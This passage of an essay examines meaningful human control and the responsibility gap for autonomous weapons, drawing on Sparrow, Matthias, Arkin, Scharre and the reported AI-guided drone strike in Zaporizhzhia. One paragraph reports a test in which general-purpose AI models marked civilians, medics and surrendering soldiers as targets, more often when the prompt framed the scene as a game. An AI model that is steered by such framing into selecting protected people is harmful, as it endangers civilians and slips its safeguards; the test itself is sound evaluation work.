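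Wood makes the opposite complaint, that the principle can be too restrictive. If meaningful control requires a person to direct or supervise each individual attack, then no weapon out of the loop can ever have it, and a principle that sounds like guidance for using such weapons is really "a ban in disguise". The requirement would also rule out missile defences, which often have to react faster than people can, and munitions that scatter several warheads, whose strikes nobody supervises one by one.

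"Disguise" is an odd word to use against Human Rights Watch, which has openly argued that only a ban can secure control over individual attacks. The complaint against Article 36 depends on how one reads "attack". Wood points out that an attack in IHL can be larger than a single strike, but Moyes said the same in 2016, and he made the ability to intervene conditional on how long the weapon operates. On that reading, several warheads fired at one line of tanks can belong to one attack, based on one human judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with missile defences through an exception at level 4. Wood has a real disagreement with them here, because the exception still excludes a defence that works without supervision.

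Wood also thinks that tracking is too strong, and gives the counterexample of an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that a colleague with a medical condition is coming and will find the room too cold. The thermostat can't detect or respond to this moral reason, but he still controls it, and the fault lies in his forgetfulness. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and uses that control criminally. Wood adds that international law doesn't require a weapon to understand reasons.

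Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer part of this. They require the whole system of people and devices to respond to reasons, so a simple device can belong to a system that tracks reasons as long as the people around it notice them. Had Wood remembered his colleague, he would have turned the heating up. The variant in which he can change the setting only in the early morning is harder for them to answer, since no reason, however strong, can make a difference for the rest of the day. A drone without a link is in the same position from launch onwards. Whether to call this "control, badly used" or "no control" depends on the question being asked. Wood's usage suits the question of whom to blame, while tracking suits the question of whether anything could still have protected the people affected.

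Wood largely acknowledges a drawback of his permissive definition. Under this definition, a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when its use is reckless or unlawful, so establishing control does little by itself to show that an attack was permissible. Protection comes from the restrictions on place, time and target, and only if users choose them conscientiously. Wood assumes throughout that states and soldiers act in good faith, arguing that rules are pointless against those who do not. But an inspector who does not trust them can, at least sometimes, check whether they meet a requirement to keep a working link or obtain a second approval.

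Wood is stricter than most about decision support systems, which leave every final choice to a person. Users may come to defer to the software, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. He calls a system used this way *will-offloading* and holds that its users no longer have meaningful control, even though they approve each strike. By his standard, an officer who confirms a list of targets could have less control than one who carefully plans an attack and then launches a drone that nobody can recall.

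## Responsibility and the responsibility gap

Much of the case for meaningful human control is that, without it, nobody would be responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people. Whether that is true depends on what "responsible" means. The word covers at least five things:

- *Causing a harm.* A storm can cause a death, and so can a falling drone, without anyone being at fault.
- *Being blameworthy.* Others may fairly resent or condemn a person for what they did.
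- *Being answerable.* A person owes others an explanation of their reasons, and sometimes an apology.
- *Being legally liable.* A court may punish a person or order them to pay compensation.
- *Having a duty to prevent harm.* An officer has this duty before anything has gone wrong.

A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) describes a mountain-rescue commander who orders rangers to attempt a risky rescue of an injured climber who will die without help. The rescue fails, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision, but isn't to blame if the risk was reasonable. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) describe a company that sells a valuable malaria drug, knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even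 if it was right to sell the drug.

Blame usually requires knowledge and control, meaning that the person knew or should have known the relevant facts and could have acted differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists the corresponding excuses: coercion, an outcome the person could not have foreseen, and an inability to make the decision. What a person should have known matters a great deal in war. An officer who never asked how a drone performed in tests can't plead ignorance of the results.

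### Machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the way people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual, or common understanding, specifies how the machine will behave, and this gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when machines learn:

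1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control in detail.
3. Therefore neither of them is responsible for the particular things it does as a result.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this wait. Since the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, however good the programmer. Matthias adds that the responsibility gap will grow, because society won't give up such machines when simpler ones cannot do the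 same work.

The argument's weakness is that people can know how often a machine fails without knowing when it will. Matthias replies that a statistic guarantees nothing about a single case, which is true, but someone who drops bricks from a roof is to blame for the risk even without knowing whom a brick will hit. He concedes in a footnote that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue. It may be the main point for weapons, since the people who decide to sell or launch one can still choose not to.

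Not every autonomous drone learns while in use, and nothing reported about the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia suggests that it did. If its software was fixed before launch, its makers could have tested the same software that later flew. But a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so they would have had to infer its behaviour from tests, which cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

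### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the gap into a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are clearly trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human had done the same, it would be a war crime. Sparrow asks whom to put on trial, and argues as follows:

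1. It is wrong to fight with a type of weapon if, typically, nobody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for the choices of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible for them either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. There is nobody else.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the opening premise on two grounds. First, killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. Second, if nobody were responsible, war crimes would be impossible to prosecute, with disastrous effects on how people fight. The premise includes the word "typically" because accidents for which nobody is to blame happen in every war, and Sparrow accepts them as regrettable exceptions.

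In his view, programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, because whoever uses it anyway takes over the responsibility. Nor are they responsible if the weapon learns from experience, because blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow makes an exception for negligent programmers, and Simpson and Müller show how much this exception can cover. They compare weapons with bridges. An engineer must build a bridge to a required degree of reliability (its *tolerance level*), an official must inspect it, and drivers must respect its weight limit. Similarly, regulators would set a standard for autonomous weapons, engineers would build to it, and commanders would keep to the stated conditions of use. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting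 deaths. Sparrow still seems right that engineers who did everything required of them are not to blame. But he makes it too easy for engineers to shift responsibility by giving a warning. If they know that their software cannot distinguish a military fuel depot from a petrol station, and that the buyer intends to use it over cities, they are still to blame even if they disclose the limitation.

### The commander's risk

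An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote, which he considers similar to other long-range weapons. His argument concerns weapons that choose their own targets in a fuller sense, so that orders influence their actions but do not determine them. Punishing the officer for what such a weapon does would mean punishing someone for a decision they did not control. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own decisions but are too immature to be responsible for them.

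Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. They hold that Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is plainly responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed. Likewise, an adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, because the learner is not yet competent. This is a good answer when a commander uses a weapon that is unfit for the task, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a careful commander's thoroughly tested weapon kills a prisoner.

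Himmelreich addresses this harder case by defining control. A commander has control over an outcome if there is some order for which both of the following hold:

- If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. By this definition, the commander did not control whether those soldiers died, because in similar situations the drone would have attacked something else, or nothing. But the commander did control a broader outcome, in which the drone is on patrol and bombs either some target or none. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which of them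 dies, but is obviously responsible. In the same way, he argues, the commander is answerable for imposing the risk.

However, the broader outcome includes everything that could happen once the drone is in the air, so controlling it is little more than controlling the launch. Someone who launches a perfectly safe drone has the same kind of control. A reckless commander differs from a careful one in the size of the risk, the reason for taking it and what the commander knew, and Himmelreich largely sets the knowledge condition aside. His reply still refutes the claim that lack of control always clears the commander of responsibility. Some will dislike its implication that two commanders who take the same risk for the same reasons are equally responsible, even if only one of the drones kills anyone.

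### The machine as culprit or subordinate

Sparrow argues that a weapon could be to blame only if it could be punished, which would require that it could suffer and that its suffering mattered to us. If we later learned that the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person in danger. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, cite a blunter version from an IBM training manual, which concludes that computers must never make management decisions because they can never be accountable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the opposing view. Even if punishing some future robot had merit, a drone that destroys itself on impact could not be punished.

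Some lawyers have proposed treating the weapon as a subordinate whose crimes its commander failed to prevent. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be criminally liable even if they neither ordered nor wanted a crime. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) sets out the doctrine's three elements: there must be a superior-subordinate relationship; the superior must have known about the crime, or meet a standard such as "should have known"; and the superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it.

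Spadaro argues that command responsibility cannot apply to machines, although the doctrine looks promising because it already covers commanders who are not present and do not control every act. To decide whether someone is a superior, courts consider powers such as promoting, disciplining or investigating subordinates, which make sense only between people. Supporters of applying the doctrine to autonomous weapons point out that a commander can withdraw such a weapon or limit where it operates, but this is true of every other weapon, and no one regards those as subordinates. The doctrine also requires an underlying crime, including a mental element such as intent, which a machine cannot have. Treating a human operator as the subordinate does not solve this problem if the operator did not intend the crime either.

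Command responsibility still applies to the conduct of the people in a unit. A superior who learns that a drone crew is deliberately firing at civilians has a duty to stop them, whatever software the drone uses.

### Shared responsibility and responsibility accepted in advance

Sparrow considers possible culprits one at a time, which makes it easy to overlook responsibility shared by a group. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves the problem because it already distributes responsibility. Those who write the rules, approve the weapon, plan the mission and order the launch could each be responsible for their own part.

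Dividing responsibility among several people works if at least one of them acted badly, but it does not create responsibility where nobody is seriously at fault. Ten people may each make a small, excusable error and together cause a terrible result. Tracing also fails if none of them understands both the weapon and their own role. Sharing responsibility can make matters worse if everyone assumes that someone else has checked. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, therefore insists that the moral burden must not be diluted or shifted away from the people who decide when and how to use force.

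An army could instead name one officer who accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the drone does. Matthias already holds that an operator who uses a machine as specified signals such acceptance, and Devitt proposes that commanders record their decisions in written directives before launch. An officer can promise to explain what happened, and a government can promise to pay compensation, but agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone guilty, just as confessing to murder does not make an innocent person a murderer.

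Sparrow concedes that holding the officer responsible seems to be the only possible solution, but he thinks this merely shifts the injustice from the victims, whose deaths nobody would otherwise answer for, to the officer, who may be punished for something beyond their control. A volunteer who understood the weapon and was free to refuse has little to complain about, whereas a soldier who launched it under orders has much more.

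### Gaps with ordinary weapons

Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons could cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but they deny that this rules the weapons out, since other technology does the same. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths are tragic but nobody's fault. Devitt (2021) makes a similar point in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* about weapons that act at a distance. For most of the history of such weapons, people regarded unintended deaths as terrible but not immoral if circumstances changed between the shot and the impact and those who fired had done their best.

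People who use a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians on the enemy's side did not ask for autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller reply that these civilians would benefit too if the weapons put them at less risk than an all-human army would. They make this a condition of using the weapons, and add that the risk must be as low as technology allows. Whether any weapon meets these conditions is a factual question. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem.

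The comparison with a bridge collapse is a good reply to anyone who demands a culprit for every death, but it is less reassuring about drones that fly without a communications link. After a collapse, engineers can examine the concrete and the weather records to find out whether anyone was negligent. If a drone leaves no record of what it detected, investigators may be unable to tell a blameless accident from a reckless launch, and people might then excuse both.

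### The moral crumple zone

When a complicated system fails, the public and the authorities usually want someone to blame, and the person nearest to the controls is easy to find. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which operators took the blame for systems they only partly controlled. These operators serve as a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame to the benefit of the technology and the people behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

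During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. They had misread the situation, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Newspapers nevertheless reported human error as the main cause.

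Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring computers than flying. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Elish points out that news coverage concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other aircraft.

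In a third case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

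The operators in these cases made mistakes, or were at least inattentive, so some blame may be fair. Because Elish chose the accidents to illustrate a pattern, they don't show how common it is. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of investigation had found the fault, which the technicians could not have seen. This suggests that a slow, technical inquiry protects operators better than an immediate search for a culprit.

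Sparrow feared that armies would unfairly punish commanders, and Elish's cases make that fear more credible. They also show a danger in requiring a person to approve every attack, since there will then always be someone to blame, however little that person could have done to prevent a mistake. Suppose a soldier on the peacekeeping patrol shoots a farmer because the drone's software labelled the farmer's shovel a rifle. An inquiry will begin with the soldier, but it should also ask who bought the software, whether anyone tested it on shovels, and whether anyone told the patrol how often it was wrong.

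### Criminal intent and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On the Ukrainian investigators' account, the people who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia helped to cause three deaths and have a great deal to explain. Whether they are to blame depends on what they knew about the petrol station and the drone. Different people may have trained the software, chosen the station and launched the drone, and a junior launch crew could easily become a crumple zone, blamed for decisions that others made.

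Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing in November 2026, argues that a criminal court would struggle to convict any of the people involved in an attack by a drone that has lost its link. International criminal law requires intent connected with a specific attack. Once the link is lost, only what people did before launch can show that intent, and at that stage they have specified a category of target without seeing the actual object. Nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected or was aiming at. He concludes that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to be prosecuted. The attack may still have broken IHL, which requires attackers to verify their targets. He calls this an enforcement gap, because there may be a violation but nobody a court can punish for it.

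The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has defended the contrary view that existing law already applies to whoever deploys the weapon. On this view, these people remain responsible for its effects and for the precautions they took even if the link is cut, because they still had to make judgements before launch.

For Zaporizhzhia, the contrary view is stronger than Castellanos-Jankiewicz allows. The operators apparently chose the petrol station itself. If they knew that it served only civilians, they intended to attack a civilian object, and a prosecutor would not need to prove what the software detected. Their intent towards the three victims is harder to prove. But under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person also intends a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and anyone who tries to blow up propane tanks in a city can expect to kill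 people nearby. The defence could answer that deaths were likely but not certain, or that the planners believed the station was supplying the army. It could also point to the collision with the wall, because the people did not die in the way that the operators had planned. The prosecution would have an easier case in a court that accepted recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk.

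His argument fits the reported test near Bakhmut better, because people there specified only an area. If a drone had killed a surrendering soldier, a prosecutor would have had no decision about a specific target to examine and no recording of the attack. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes too far when he suggests that the human soldier making a deliberate choice is becoming a legal fiction, because even in the Bakhmut test people deliberately chose to let the drones attack without supervision.

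### States and manufacturers

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. International law treats what soldiers do as the conduct of their state, which must make reparation for violations. Nobody has to prove what a particular officer intended, so the gap in individual responsibility matters much less. Spadaro notes that the treaty rules on commanders' duties set obligations for states, whereas the statutes of international courts deal with individual guilt.

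State responsibility could therefore provide compensation for the families in Zaporizhzhia, but only if someone could make Russia pay, and Russia has not even acknowledged the strike. Holding the state responsible would not reveal who chose the petrol station and why, which Sparrow thinks is part of what relatives are owed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. He criticises the latest report by the CCW's experts for assigning these companies no responsibility.

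"The companies that build them" can mean very different firms. Nvidia made a small general-purpose computer that anyone could buy, and nothing suggests it knew of the computer's use in an attack drone. The developers who trained the drone's software to find propane tanks knew much more about its purpose. They might share criminal guilt if they knowingly helped with an unlawful attack. Nvidia's responsibility, if any, would more plausibly be a duty to keep its products from reaching weapon makers.

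Under *strict liability*, a company must pay for certain harms even if it was not at fault, and Simpson and Müller stress that such a payment implies no blame. Victims would not have to prove what a programmer knew, and companies would have a financial reason to test their products. Strict liability fits some harms better than others. In Matthias's example, a candle maker is responsible for an explosion because the candle did not behave as specified. By that reasoning, a drone maker might have to pay when its product hits the wrong building, but not when it destroys the target the customer chose.

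In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. Arms makers are harder to tackle in one respect, because their customer is often the government that would have to enforce the law against them. A state that orders a weapon for use abroad has little reason to make its supplier compensate the people the weapon kills there.

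## Consequences: when human control saves lives and when it costs them

Strict liability might make drone makers test their products more carefully, and that is an argument for it whether or not they deserve to pay. Consequentialists think about all responsibility this way. For them, blaming or punishing someone is justified, like any other act, by the harm it prevents. This *forward-looking* responsibility should fall on whoever can best reduce the harm, who may not be the person closest to it.

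Holding a launch crew liable is often a poor choice if the crew cannot recall its drone. Punishing the crew may deter reckless launches, but it won't correct the software or stop a general from ordering flights over a city. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* discusses two other candidates for liability, companies that develop faulty systems and soldiers whose negligence kills civilians. A consequentialist would ask how many deaths each kind of liability would prevent and what else it would discourage, since officers who fear prosecution for any mistake may fail to act against a real threat.

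Critics object that this reasoning would allow a court to punish an innocent officer if doing so frightened others into being careful. Consequentialists usually answer that scapegoating works badly, because soldiers have less reason to be careful when they see that it does not protect them from punishment. That is probably true, but it protects the innocent officer only if other people would find out that the officer was innocent.

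If responsibility matters only for its effects, so does human control. Requiring an operator to approve each strike is then a safety measure, worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### Whether machines could behave better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. His argument needs four premises, the last of them mostly implicit:

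1. Soldiers often mistreat or kill civilians out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. Engineers can build machines that have no such emotions and no need to protect themselves, so the machines can hold their fire when in doubt.
3. Machines will distinguish lawful from unlawful targets at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Armies will use these abilities to spare civilians.

If all four are true, fewer civilians will die. Arkin adds in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that there may then be a moral imperative to use such machines.

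There is good evidence that some soldiers behave badly. In a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office, cited by Arkin, about 10% of the soldiers and marines surveyed in Iraq said they had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked a civilian. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone, and 17% of respondents thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. People tend to understate their own misconduct, so the true rates of misconduct may be higher. But the survey covered ground troops, and Olsthoorn (2022) suggests in *Killing from a Safe Distance* that drone pilots far from the battlefield may already be less prone to frustration and revenge. If so, replacing a remote pilot with software would prevent less misconduct than replacing a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

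Emotions can also restrain people. Arkin mentions a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians dispute the figure, but soldiers surely feel some reluctance to kill, which machines do not.

One advantage of machines is that they can hold fire when in doubt. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching car will stop may die, whereas an army that lets a machine wait risks losing some equipment. However, somebody has to decide how much doubt should prevent an attack. An army gets nothing for its money if a disposable drone on a one-way flight never attacks, so it has a reason to let the drone attack despite more doubt.

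Arkin concedes that the third premise is not yet true. His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, and the unsolved problems he lists include telling combatants from civilians and recognising people who are out of the fight. He expects machines to outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

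The fourth premise is the weakest. More accurate weapons spare civilians only if the people using them want to. Arkin's own list of reasons why civilians die in war includes ethnic cleansing, punishment of a population and deliberate strategy. These are often policies, and a machine without anger would carry them out as efficiently as any other order. It could refuse only if someone had built in that ability, which, as Arkin notes, armies may be reluctant to allow. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 2, 2026* finds that Russian forces have typically used drone innovations to maximise civilian harm.

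### Error rates outside trials

AI has improved enormously since Arkin wrote, but armies have not published how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong people in real use, and his third premise depends on that rate. The nearest available figure is the success rate of strikes. According to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kateryna Bondar has written that AI navigation raised this rate for Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. A strike that destroys a bus because the operators mistook the bus for a troop carrier would presumably count as a success. Better navigation may still protect bystanders, since a drone that misses its target can explode near someone else.

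In November 2026 the American company Vals AI published a test of 14 general-purpose AI models. It created nearly 200 views of a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked the models to mark the military targets. *AI Against the Rules of War* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that the models sometimes marked civilians, medics, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses and GPT-6 Astra in only 6%. When the prompt described the scene as part of a computer game, these figures rose to 75% for Claude and 92% for GPT-6 Astra. The test was about safeguards against military use, so the percentages show how often a model marked anything, right or wrong. They can't serve as error rates for drones, which run much smaller models, but they show that a model's output can depend heavily on how the prompt describes the scene.

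Even a careful trial may not predict performance in war. Older air defences follow rules that engineers can trace. Trained systems differ in this respect, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably predict what they will do outside their training conditions. For example, an error rate measured on a test range in summer may not hold in a snow-covered city.

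The war in Iran also does not show whether people make more mistakes or fewer with AI decision support than without it. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a decision support system, in the campaign. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* contrasts promises of AI precision with about 1,700 reported civilian deaths. These deaths are a reason to distrust the promises, but civilians also die in lawful attacks, and nobody knows how many would have died without the software.

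Much also depends on what an autonomous drone replaces. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that some experts want weapons to be required to carry AI in the future, because shells and unguided bombs cannot identify what they will hit. This is a reasonable argument for replacing shells with autonomous drones, but not for replacing a pilot who has a clear picture and a working link.

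### The principle of unnecessary risk

Soldiers' lives count too. The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends a *principle of unnecessary risk*, which Olsthoorn quotes in full. It holds that a commander who orders someone to accomplish a good goal must, other things being equal, choose means that do not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. Strawser concludes that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted drones in justified operations. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes him describing these drones as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters away from their enemies.

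Strawser presents this as a duty to soldiers, but a consequentialist can accept something similar because a soldier's death is a harm. The argument also seems to support autonomy, since Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and a drone without a pilot would remove that risk. Yet Strawser rejects this step, insisting in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* on the involvement of a human agent "who's morally responsible".

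His principle applies only to good goals, so it doesn't permit an aggressor to do anything. And a method that is safer for soldiers may be more dangerous for civilians. In the Kosovo War of 1999, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. Olsthoorn quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook, who observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. Remotely piloted drones can avoid this trade-off, since they can fly low and slowly and send back detailed pictures. If a drone has no link to its operator, nobody sees the pictures, and civilians lose part of the benefit.

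### An expected-harm comparison

Suppose that software proposes *N* attacks and that a proportion *e* of the proposals are wrong, meaning that they would hit people or objects that the law protects. An operator reviews every proposal and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. Each wrong strike does an amount of harm *h*. Reviewing also has a total cost *d*, because during the delay some targets escape and kill people later, and because the operator rejects some correct proposals. Requiring approval then does more good than harm if

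*N · e · c · h > d*

The software makes *N · e* wrong proposals, the operator stops *N · e · c* of them, and each stop prevents harm *h*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong, each wrong strike kills two people, and delay causes 30 deaths. Without review, the 50 wrong strikes would kill 100 people.

| Share of wrong proposals caught (*c*) | Wrong strikes stopped | Deaths prevented | Deaths from delay | Net effect of requiring approval |
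|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 30 | 50 lives saved |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 30 | 20 lives saved |
| 30% | 15 | 30 | 30 | None |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 30 | 20 lives lost |

Only the operator's performance, *c*, changes between rows; the weapon and the rule stay the same. Requiring approval saves lives on balance only if *c* is above *d* / (*N · e · h*), which is 30% here. *AI, International Law, and the Minab Test* points out that human control may be merely nominal if the operator lacks the time and critical judgement to evaluate a recommendation. In that case *c* is close to zero, and approval causes more deaths than it prevents while appearing to protect people. Measuring *c* in practice requires experiments on attention and trust.

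Better software weakens the case for human approval. If only 1% of proposals were wrong, even a perfect operator could save at most 20 lives, while delay would cause 30 deaths. A larger number of attacks would strengthen the case only if *c* and *d* stayed the same. The American campaign in Iran averaged roughly one target every four minutes, day and night. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, so each decision could have taken longer than that, but *c* will fall if the number of targets grows faster than the number of reviewers.

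The calculation also goes wrong if the operator and the software make the same mistakes. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says that at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* describes reports that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, which labelled the school a military objective, and that nobody had sufficiently checked it against newer images. A reviewer who consulted the same records would not have caught the mistake.

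Suppose, in the invented example, that 30 of the 50 wrong proposals come from outdated records that the operator also uses. If the operator catches 5% of those and 60% of the other 20, they catch an average of 13.5 wrong proposals, or 27% of the total. Approval then prevents 27 deaths but leads to 30 others. An army that had measured *c* only on ordinary mistakes would estimate it at 60% and believe that approval was preventing 60 deaths.

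### One fault in every drone

Identical software makes identical mistakes, whereas pilots at least sometimes make different ones. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) therefore asks how much damage all weapons of one type could do before anyone corrected a fault. He recalls that eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though the line's location was well known.

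Average error rates do not show this danger. In one hypothetical fleet, each of 1,000 strikes has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. In another, there is a 5% chance that a hidden flaw makes all 1,000 wrong. The expected number of wrong strikes is 50 for both, but the first fleet will almost never produce more than 75, while the second will produce either none or 1,000. If the flaw appears only in unusual conditions, tests may well miss it.

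Even a slow human can save many lives when drones share a fault like this. Someone who notices the pattern after 20 wrong strikes and grounds the fleet prevents the other 980. Scharre values people in the loop largely because they can limit the damage, even if they don't prevent the first failure. Human approval is less valuable when the operator makes the same mistakes as the software. It becomes more valuable when the drones all make the same mistakes, provided that somebody sees the results, which drones flying without a link can't send back.

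Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can fix every drone much faster than an army can correct all its soldiers. Some military organisations also manage dangerous technology very well. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes research on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records, and notes that scholars have proposed them as a model for autonomous weapons. That model looks harder to follow for a wartime workshop that makes cheap drones and often changes their software.

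### Effects beyond the attack

The comparison so far assumes a fixed number of attacks, but weapons that carry little physical or political risk for their users may lead to more of them. The foreword to *Killing by Remote Control* accepts that remotely controlled weapons can be highly discriminating, but notes that they make targeted killing safer for the killers and "politically more palatable". Olsthoorn points out that drones may kill fewer civilians than manned aircraft would, but they kill more than not using force. Autonomy could make attacks easier still by removing the need for trained pilots. Whether that is bad depends on which operations it makes possible, since a government might also hesitate less to stop a massacre.

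Proliferation matters because a careful state cannot keep the technology to itself. *Moralities of Drone Violence* (Enemark, 2023) recounts that only Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States used armed drones until 2015. By 2023, an estimated 19 states had carried out drone strikes. The hardware for autonomy is even easier to obtain. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia module in a Russian cruise missile, marked as made in March 2025, after sweeping Western export restrictions had taken effect. Restraint may do little to keep components from others who want to build these weapons, but trained software, tactics and battlefield data are harder to copy, and a state that declines to export them may at least slow the spread.

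Autonomous drones could also cause unintended escalation, which Scharre lists among the main risks of autonomous weapons. Suppose that two hostile states patrol a disputed strait with autonomous drones. One drone misreads a manoeuvre and fires, and the other side's drones fire back within seconds, before either commander knows about the mistake. The delay from requiring human approval would give people time to find out what happened, so *d* would be negative. This risk is still largely conjecture, and losing an uncrewed aircraft gives a government less reason to retaliate than the death of a pilot. But the possible harm is so large that even a small probability of escalation could outweigh many lives saved in ordinary attacks.

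Drone strikes can also turn local people against the side that carries them out. Olsthoorn cites journalists who found that people in parts of Pakistan regarded drones as dishonourable and cowardly, and a Pakistani Taliban commander who claimed that each attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. The commander had an obvious interest in saying so. These drones were remotely piloted, and removing the pilot might deepen the resentment or might make no difference to people who never saw the pilot.

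### Single attacks and general rules

Harms of this kind rarely show up in the calculation for one strike. An *act consequentialist* judges each attack separately and concludes that a commander should skip approval whenever doing so would save lives. For a *rule consequentialist*, the commander should keep to the rule that would have the best results if armies generally followed it.

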